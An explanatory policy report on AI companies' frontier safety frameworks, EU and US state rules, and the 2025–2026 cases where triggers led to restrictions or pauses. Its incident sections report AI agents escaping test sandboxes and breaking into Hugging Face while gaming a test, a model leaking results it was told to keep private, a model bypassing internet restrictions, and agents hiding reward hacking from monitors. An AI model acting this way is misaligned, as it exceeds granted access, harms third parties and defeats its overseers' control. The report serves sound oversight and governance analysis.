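In December 2025, SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria on how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern their decisions. For each company and criterion, the team recorded a score, quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%.

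| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The companies' best scores were lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, which covers whether a company sets a risk tolerance and turns it into indicators for the level of risk and the strength of safeguards. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so copying a competitor's tolerance would not have given a company a good one.

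Governance had the largest gap between the median and highest scores. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. These gaps should be easier to close, since a company can appoint an executive in charge of risk without better methods for estimating risk.

SaferAI's study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like a pause in development.

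The scores depend on SaferAI's view of what a good framework contains. SaferAI advocates quantified risk management and scored the frameworks against the procedure by Campos and colleagues. Three people worked on both the procedure and the scoring. A company that distrusts numerical risk estimates for good reasons would lose points. The study also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could raise its score by publishing a tolerance it could not measure. The findings on vague wording depend less on SaferAI's criteria, because readers can check the quotations. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, so their scores don't reflect their current commitments.

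### The EU's code of practice, step by step

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter sets out a full decision procedure. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

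Suppose a signatory is training a model that might help criminals carry out the billion-dollar attack. The signatory first has to choose trigger points for lighter tests, which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. For example, it could run an automated set of hacking tasks whenever the training compute doubles, and every three months after release. These tests don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation, but they can show that one is needed.

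In the full assessment, the signatory must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. This goes further than any of the four company frameworks, but the code leaves the format open. The signatory may give percentages and amounts in euros, or write "unlikely" and "high impact", or simply "moderate". One assessor might use "unlikely" for a chance of 1 in 10 and another for 1 in 1,000.

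The company then needs criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It may add risk estimates to the tiers but doesn't have to. It must also describe which safeguards each tier would require and explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

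The company must apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that attackers bypass. The code doesn't specify the margin's size. Anthropic's experience suggests that a fixed number would be difficult to use. Its first policy included a margin of six times the effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it could not confidently predict with its techniques whether a model was that far from a threshold.

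Under the code, the company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This cycle of acting and reassessing applies to any graduated rule, and it makes the code much closer to a trigger rule than a simple duty to report.

Finally, the signatory has to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer that needs nine months to secure its model weights could tell from this forecast whether it has to start now. The probability of reaching a level of ability by a certain date is easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, because the date eventually arrives.

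METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template based mainly on the code. It has sections for analysing risks, deciding whether to accept them and estimating timelines for reaching higher tiers. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the code.

The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could each estimate that a model adds 40 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the attack. One could set its limit at 10 in 10,000 and withhold the model, while the other could set its limit at 100 in 10,000 and release it. Both would have followed the procedure if they could justify their limits. A third could base its decision on tiers of ability instead of a limit on probability, although it would still have to take its estimate into account.

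OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company can apply these steps. It covers OpenAI's duties under both the EU code and California's law, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for the company's own practice (OpenAI, 2026). The company reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But its three published tiers for cyberattacks describe only what a model can do. The second tier largely repeats the High level of the Preparedness Framework, and the third repeats the Critical level.

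As a safety margin, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. This is sensible when tests are inconclusive, but it doesn't show how much risk the company would accept after adding safeguards. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion, and an outsider would learn more from those records than from the tiers.

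### What US state laws require once a risk has been assessed

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies in response, and how it uses its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

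The developer has to publish a summary of its assessment of a new model by the time it deploys the model. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't forbid the developer to release a model that it has found to be dangerous. Whether it can do so depends on its own framework, which it must follow. The developer can weaken a trigger in the framework, but if it changes the framework in a material way, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

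The law thus turns a voluntary promise into a duty, and developers can be fined for breaking it. According to SaferAI's study, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court can check a promise to restrict access above 10 in 10,000 much more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate". The law could therefore encourage developers to make vaguer promises, even though a good trigger rule needs to be specific.

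Companies can also divide their promises between documents. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that California's law requires. Its instruction to halt development at the Critical level is in a different document, the Preparedness Framework, so the law may not cover it. Anthropic likewise deals with the law's definitions in separate compliance documents. Companies may want this separation so that they can promise more than the law requires and revise those promises as they learn. But readers have to check which document each trigger is in to know whether it is enforceable.

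New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments replaced this ban with duties similar to California's. The ban didn't specify the probability at which a risk became unreasonable, but it would have tied a finding about risk directly to a decision not to deploy.

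### Numbers for severity, words for probability

California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. The companies vary in how precisely they describe severity, but all describe likelihood, or the model's contribution to it, in words rather than numbers.

| Source | How severe | How likely, or how much the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
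| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A "meaningful" increase in risk |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse | Attackers become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm |
| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | The model could "substantially contribute" |

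Lawmakers have a good reason to quantify severity. Investigators can count the deaths and losses after an attack, but they can't tell from a single attack whether its probability had been 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

Before an attack, the developer's duties depend on the probability, and the law doesn't make clear whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion is "material". "Significantly more likely" is also ambiguous, because the same relative increase adds far more risk when the starting probability is high.

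Precise severity figures can also mislead. Twenty separate attacks that each cost $100 million do $2 billion in damage, but none reaches California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. Thresholds can differ even between one company's documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses California's figure to define a catastrophe, while its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as damage at least a hundred times greater.

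Vague terms such as "reasonable" and "material" have some advantages. Courts often have to interpret them, and their decisions make the meaning clearer over time. A numerical limit that nobody can measure against would only look more exact. But courts can clarify a term only by deciding cases, and for the worst harms from AI there may be no cases until it is too late to prevent the harm.

Some people in the industry are also uneasy about describing AI risk as a probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. But an estimate of residual risk already reflects such choices, since it falls when a developer adds effective safeguards.

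### How closely do these rules tie a probability to an action?

The EU code links risk estimates to action most closely. Signatories must estimate the probability of harm, decide whether the risk is acceptable and hold back the model if it isn't. But the code neither sets a probability above which a model is too dangerous nor requires companies to set one. California's law requires developers to assess risks and follow their own frameworks, so a probability triggers action only if the developer has chosen to include that rule. None of the four large developers has put such a probability in its framework.

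The EU code and California's law would both allow a developer to adopt the opening rule. The developer could publish a limit of 10 in 10,000 on the added yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack and restrict access to any model whose estimate is higher. The code allows its tiers to include risk estimates, and California would require the developer to follow the limit once it was in the developer's framework.

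Developers have little reason to publish a risk limit voluntarily. A company that does so could break the law by exceeding its limit, while a competitor that promises only "acceptable" risk could release a similar model without an obvious breach. Risk estimates are also too uncertain for a developer to be sure it is below its limit. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring every large developer to publish its estimate, its range of uncertainty and its limit, and by requiring a review at first, instead of a ban, when an estimate exceeds the limit.

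## What happened when triggers were reached in 2025 and 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, delayed or paused models in 2025 and 2026 after tests suggested that a model was dangerous or after a model caused an incident. Neither company announced in any of these cases that a probability of harm had passed a limit.

### Precautions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy at the time required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards included filters on dangerous questions and tighter security for the model's weights. Outsiders could test the filters, but had to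 rely on Anthropic's account of most of the security.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its users. The company treated it as High for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release at that level, and the company had outlined its preparations in June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had been trying to break the safeguards since May, with roughly weekly meetings and access to non-public resources, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). By OpenAI's account, the institute found failures that ordinary attackers would have had trouble reproducing, and the company strengthened the safeguards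 in response.

Both companies could act fairly easily on a mere possibility because the action did not stop either launch. A filter on questions about weapons affects few users, so a false alarm does little harm. A rule that applies whenever a company "cannot rule out" an ability is harder to follow if it calls for a halt.

The first High rating for cyberattacks caused a dispute over which safeguards it required. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking puzzles between August and November 2025, and that the company warned that coming models might reach High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first to do so. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts then claimed OpenAI had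 left out safeguards its framework required against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Both sides accepted the High rating, but the framework gave no outside body the job of deciding which safeguards it required.

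### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. AI agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident describe several warnings that OpenAI had received.

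| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board even in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
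| 4–5 July | Agents' activity made an internal service crash | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some flaws, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, contained the incident on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the alert of 27 June, and ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

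The on-call staff's decision looks worse in hindsight, and it is unclear how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But stopping a test does little harm and is easy to undo. A rule requiring staff to stop any test in which agents exceed their permitted access would have applied on 27 June, without anyone having to foresee the break-in.

OpenAI was not monitoring the reasoning of the model mainly responsible. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. When a company bases how closely it monitors a model on the abilities it expects, and underestimates them, it also loses the evidence that could correct the estimate.

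After discovering the breach, OpenAI isolated the main model's weights and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Preparedness Framework ties its requirements to capability levels, so it did not specify how long a pause after an incident should last.

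The incident is the best documented of these cases. Hugging Face detected the break-in independently. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. A committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review, according to OpenAI (2026). The pause is harder to verify because OpenAI announced it on 18 August, apparently after it had ended.

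OpenAI had also withdrawn a different internal model, known for its skill at mathematics. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that, among other things, the model published test results it had been told to keep private. OpenAI later restored limited internal access with new controls. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the controls were deliberately strict at first, and the company then relaxed them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention after access resumed, but outsiders couldn't use the model to verify this.

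In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic reacted to what its models had done, months after the earliest breach.

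### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra (later called GPT-6 Astra), and it announced this the next day. The model had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new security requirements, and a significant number of them were still paused on 18 August.

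The existing rule called for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, which it had to work out during the pause. The company isolated its test environments more strictly and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had reached Critical. This did not necessarily break the rule, since the new requirements applied by then. But OpenAI had written them under pressure, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

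The designation on 1 September rested on tests and expert assessments. For example, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also published evidence that its safeguards had improved:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% |

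Astra therefore complied with 8.5% of the harmful requests, nearly five times less often than Sol, which complied with 41%. If Astra's help were five times as valuable to attackers as Sol's, the risk would stay about the same. Attackers can also try again. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be 59%. OpenAI has other layers of protection, such as filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so these figures overstate what attackers would get. If the 0% result came from 100 tests, for instance, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

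OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not give a probability for the harm that remained or say what refusal rate would have been too low. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group recommends.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The Critical rating thus led to partial restrictions, and OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of the first warning.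 Outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay because they don't know when OpenAI had originally planned to release the model.

### The September pause

In August, OpenAI also set a time limit for handling the most serious alerts. If its safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

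On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. The training run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported. If the alert was in the most serious category, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

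OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models because a safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe enough, had relied on a false assumption. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, though the monitors detected it. A failed assumption is a practical trigger because nobody has to estimate a probability to notice it, but it only works if the developer has written down the right assumptions.

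OpenAI also required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap, and then to attack its own systems again, before resuming training. Teams of AI agents found more ways to escape, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI counted as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI abandoned the model that had caused the pause.

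OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore decided alone whether it had met its own conditions.

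### How fast can OpenAI respond now?

OpenAI published accounts of its improved monitoring in October and November 2026. All the response times in them are self-reported. High-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. When the company replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new system, an alert went out about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face.

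The replay is encouraging but probably overstates how well the system works. OpenAI had already used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising the same types of behaviour, so they could take longer to detect an unfamiliar type. The figures also exclude misbehaviour that the monitors miss. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. It now leaves rewards unchanged when a monitor raises an alarm, so that training does not teach models to hide misbehaviour.

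Another new system, called Control Room, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. It also blocks all output if it fails (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). It could have replaced the manual shutdown in September. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the model, and confusion over that decision contributed to the delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many stops were false alarms.

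### A shelved model and a changed rating

In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it had listed staying within an authorised scope as one of that model's strengths. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests.

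This trigger concerned how the model tends to behave, whereas the High and Critical levels concern what a model can do. The difference matters because a model that grew more willing to ignore its limits could become more dangerous without gaining new abilities.

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk came closer to a risk estimate. In August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk of its models acting against its intentions from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express. Readers cannot tell from these labels whether the estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Anthropic's policy also does not tie a particular action to either rating.

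The new rating doesn't seem to have triggered anything by itself. Anthropic halted its evaluations in response to breaches. Amodei cited early signs of self-improving AI and the Hugging Face incident when he called for slower AI development in September and offered outside evaluators greater access. He said no safety risk prompted the company's release pause in November. The higher rating may have influenced these decisions inside the company. A rule with a defined response to a "low" rating would have made any such influence visible.

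### Did findings and incidents matter more than probabilities?

Four of the nine actions described here followed findings about a model's abilities, four followed incidents, and one followed a test of a model's behaviour. None followed a published probability. The only change in a risk rating had no visible consequence.

None of the companies' frameworks contained a probability that could trigger an action, so this pattern was almost inevitable and doesn't show that such a trigger would have worked badly. On 27 June, for example, a risk estimate might have led to an earlier stop, or it might have been as wrong as OpenAI's view of the model's abilities.

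Most of what the public knows also comes from what the companies chose to disclose. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but has described only a handful of incidents in detail. If a developer reached a trigger, did nothing and kept quiet, the case would be missing from the record.

### Did rules written in advance settle the outcome?

The rules worked best in 2025, when the companies had prepared safeguards before needing them. For Astra, the Critical level gave OpenAI a reason to act on preliminary evidence within a day. OpenAI might have tightened security anyway, since the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier.

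The rules mostly determined that a company had to respond, while the people in charge decided how strongly and for how long. OpenAI and its critics interpreted the requirements for GPT-5.3-Codex differently, and the safeguards for Astra did not exist when the company first needed them. In September, the written rule did not lead to a prompt stop.

### Did the companies act at a cost to themselves?

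The companies did lose some time and money. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, abandoned one model, missed a planned release of another and now uses extra computing power for monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

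OpenAI limited these losses, however. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the August pause exempted some research, some training and all customer products. No outside audit has established how much revenue or progress the company lost. A company whose models have just broken into another business also has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint because it followed internal tests of an unreleased model, but the value of the missed release is unknown. The evidence supports the claim that companies accepted delays of weeks, but it can't show whether they would accept a delay long enough to lose their position to a competitor.

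### The cases side by side

"Delay" below means the time from the finding or warning to the action.

| Case | Finding | Rule beforehand | Action | Delay | Who decided | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with weapons not ruled out | Stronger safeguards | Filters and tighter security | None after release | Anthropic | The filters, but little of the security |
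| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possible High level in biology | Safeguards before release | Safeguards, prepared from May | None after release | OpenAI | A UK government institute tested the safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High level in cybersecurity | Safeguards, with disputed wording | Release without the disputed safeguards | None after release | OpenAI | The wording, but not how independently the model could work |
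| Internal mathematics model, 2026 | Ignored restrictions | No public rule for this case | Access withdrawn, then partly restored | Unknown | OpenAI | The results it had published, but little else |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Break-in during tests | No set length for a pause | Two-week training pause, longer for the largest run | 23 days from the June alert to containment | On-call staff at first, then the company | The break-in and the models' behaviour, but not the full pause |
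| Anthropic's breaches, 2026 | Break-ins during tests | No public rule for this case | Evaluations halted, some training paused | Months after the earliest breach | Anthropic | The disclosure, but not the full pause |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical level not ruled out, later confirmed | Halt until safeguards are specified | Partial pause, then limited release | One day to the announced pause | OpenAI | The access limits, but not the internal controls |
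| Internet access, September 2026 | False assumption in a safety case | Pause within 30 minutes for the most serious alerts | Run stopped, then an 11-day pause | About 2.5 hours after a person acknowledged the alert | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes to weaknesses they had found |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within its scope | Internal standards with no public pass mark | Release shelved | Unknown | OpenAI | That the model was missing, but not its test results |
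| Anthropic's risk rating, August 2026 | "Very low" became "low" | No action tied to the rating | None visible | Not applicable | Anthropic | The change of wording |

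## Who should estimate, decide and enforce?

In almost every case from 2025 and 2026, the company that built the model also estimated the danger, chose the response and decided when the problem was solved. A trigger rule involves six separate jobs, and a company that does all of them can weaken the rule wherever that is easiest.

### Six jobs

| Job | In the opening rule | Problem if the developer does it alone |
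|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerance | Choose the limit of 1 in 1,000 | It has little reason to count other people's losses |
| Make the estimate | Work out how much the model adds to the chance of the attack | It gains from assumptions that keep the figure low |
| Challenge the estimate | Look for missing attackers, weak tests and hopeful assumptions | Staff have to contradict colleagues just before a launch |
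| Decide | Restrict access or allow general release | It pays for a restriction, while others suffer most of the harm |
| Verify the action | Check that only vetted users have access | It can keep quiet about failures |
| Punish failure | Fine the developer or take away its permission | It has no reason to punish itself |

The developer has to do much of the estimating because it knows the model best and can test it before anyone else. But if it also chooses which estimate counts, the reported risk can be too low even when every assessor is honest. Suppose a model really adds 40 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the attack. Five assessors estimate this figure independently, and each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10. If the developer uses the lowest estimate, it will typically report about 8 in 10,000, which is below the limit of 10 in 10,000. A rule can prevent this by naming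 the assessors in advance and specifying how to combine their estimates.

Giving all six jobs to a regulator creates other problems. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion was interfering with safety. A regulator without a promotional role can be too cautious, since its officials may get more blame for one attack than for keeping a hundred useful products off the market. Someone outside the agency also has to be able to challenge its estimates.

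### What banks did with their own risk models

Banks provide the best evidence on what companies do when their own risk estimates determine how much safety they have to pay for. A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. In 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for their trading.

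Each day, the bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 day in 100. Its required capital is roughly this stated loss times a multiplier. Supervisors then count the days on which the bank lost more than it had stated. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce 2.5 such days on average. Under the Committee's "traffic-light" test, the multiplier depends on this count.

| Zone | Bad days in 250 | Multiplier in the 1996 rules |
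|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4, rising to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

If the days are independent, a bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, but only about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red zone. A bank that exceeds its stated loss on 3 days in 100 has an 87% chance of leaving the green zone. If a bank is in the yellow zone, supervisors can consider its explanation. In the red zone, they presume the model is faulty and require the bank to improve it.

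The penalty offsets an understatement of at most a quarter. A bank that understates its losses by that much and ends up in the red zone needs capital of 0.75 × 4 = 3 times the true figure, the same as an honest bank in the green zone. If it understates them by 40%, it needs only 2.4 times the true figure. The multiplier therefore can't deter large understatements unless supervisors are willing to reject the bank's model.

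In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that after a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its own risk estimates more often in the next quarter. A higher capital requirement would have hurt these banks most. Banks also understated their risk more often when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures. Market turmoil can push losses above an honest bank's estimates, but it doesn't easily explain why this happened more often at banks short of capital.

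*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines loans in Germany, where banks had begun to use their own models, approved by supervisors, to estimate how many borrowers would default. It reports that banks systematically understated this risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an early version of the study, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied.

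In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank using its own risk models must count its total risk as at least 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. This floor limits how much the bank can gain from a low estimate, and supervisors don't have to prove that the estimate is dishonest.

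### What carries over to AI

AI developers have a similar incentive, because reporting a lower risk can let them release a model sooner and spend less on safeguards, much as a bank with a lower stated loss needs less capital. But catastrophes are too rare for regulators to check developers' estimates by counting events, as the bank test does. If twenty developers each claimed that their model adds 10 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a separate billion-dollar attack, and the true figure were 100 in 10,000, there would still be an 82% chance of no such attack in a year. At the claimed rate, regulators would need 2,500 model-years to expect 2.5 attacks, the same count expected in one year of the bank test.

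They could apply the test to the steps of a risk model that do produce data. If a developer claims that at most 5% of attackers get past its safeguards, outside testers can make 100 independent attempts and fail the safeguards if at least 10 succeed. If the real share is exactly 5%, the developer has a 3% chance of failing. If it is 15%, the chance of failing is about 94%, and the regulator can replace the developer's figure with the measured one. Someone still has to judge how many criminal groups there are and how much damage they would do.

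A floor would need a standard method for estimating AI risk. Suppose such a method gave 40 in 10,000 for a model with certain test scores and safeguards, while the developer's own analysis gave 8. With the banks' floor of 72.5%, the developer would have to use 29, so the restriction would stay. This protects the public from a convenient estimate, but gives the developer little credit for safeguards that are better than usual. Bank regulators could base their formula on long records of loans and losses, but an AI formula would rest mostly on the same kind of expert judgement as the estimates it is meant to check.

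Regulators can apply one lesson from the bank studies without any formula. They should examine an estimate most closely when the developer has the most to gain from it, for example when the estimate is just below the limit or when a competitor is about to launch.

### Company committees and outside evaluators

The simplest design keeps all three jobs inside the company but gives some of them to people who do not run the product. OpenAI (2025) states that its board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Such a committee can get confidential information and act quickly, but it depends on staff to report problems. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious hacking test could continue. A committee with the power to stop the test could have done so only if someone had told it about the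 problem.

SaferAI proposes dividing the work among three parties. In the option that Touzet and colleagues outline, regulators require developers to model the risk, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with preset tolerances when deciding whether to certify an AI model for deployment. For example, a developer might report a risk of 8 in 10,000, and the auditor might find that it counted only half the criminal groups. The corrected risk would be 16 in 10,000, so a regulator with a tolerance of 10 in 10,000 would refuse certification.

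This design does most to stop a developer from adjusting the limit and the estimate until the estimate falls within the limit. It also makes the decision depend on a number that may be wrong by a factor of ten, so the regulator would need a rule for uncertain estimates and a way to ask for more evidence. Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerance and the design of the institutions to policymakers, because these are questions for democratic debate. They also list unsettled decisions, including who should audit, how to share the results and which international bodies should set standards.

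Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Their job, as quoted in the Indian Express, is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had this kind of access to new Claude models since mid-October.

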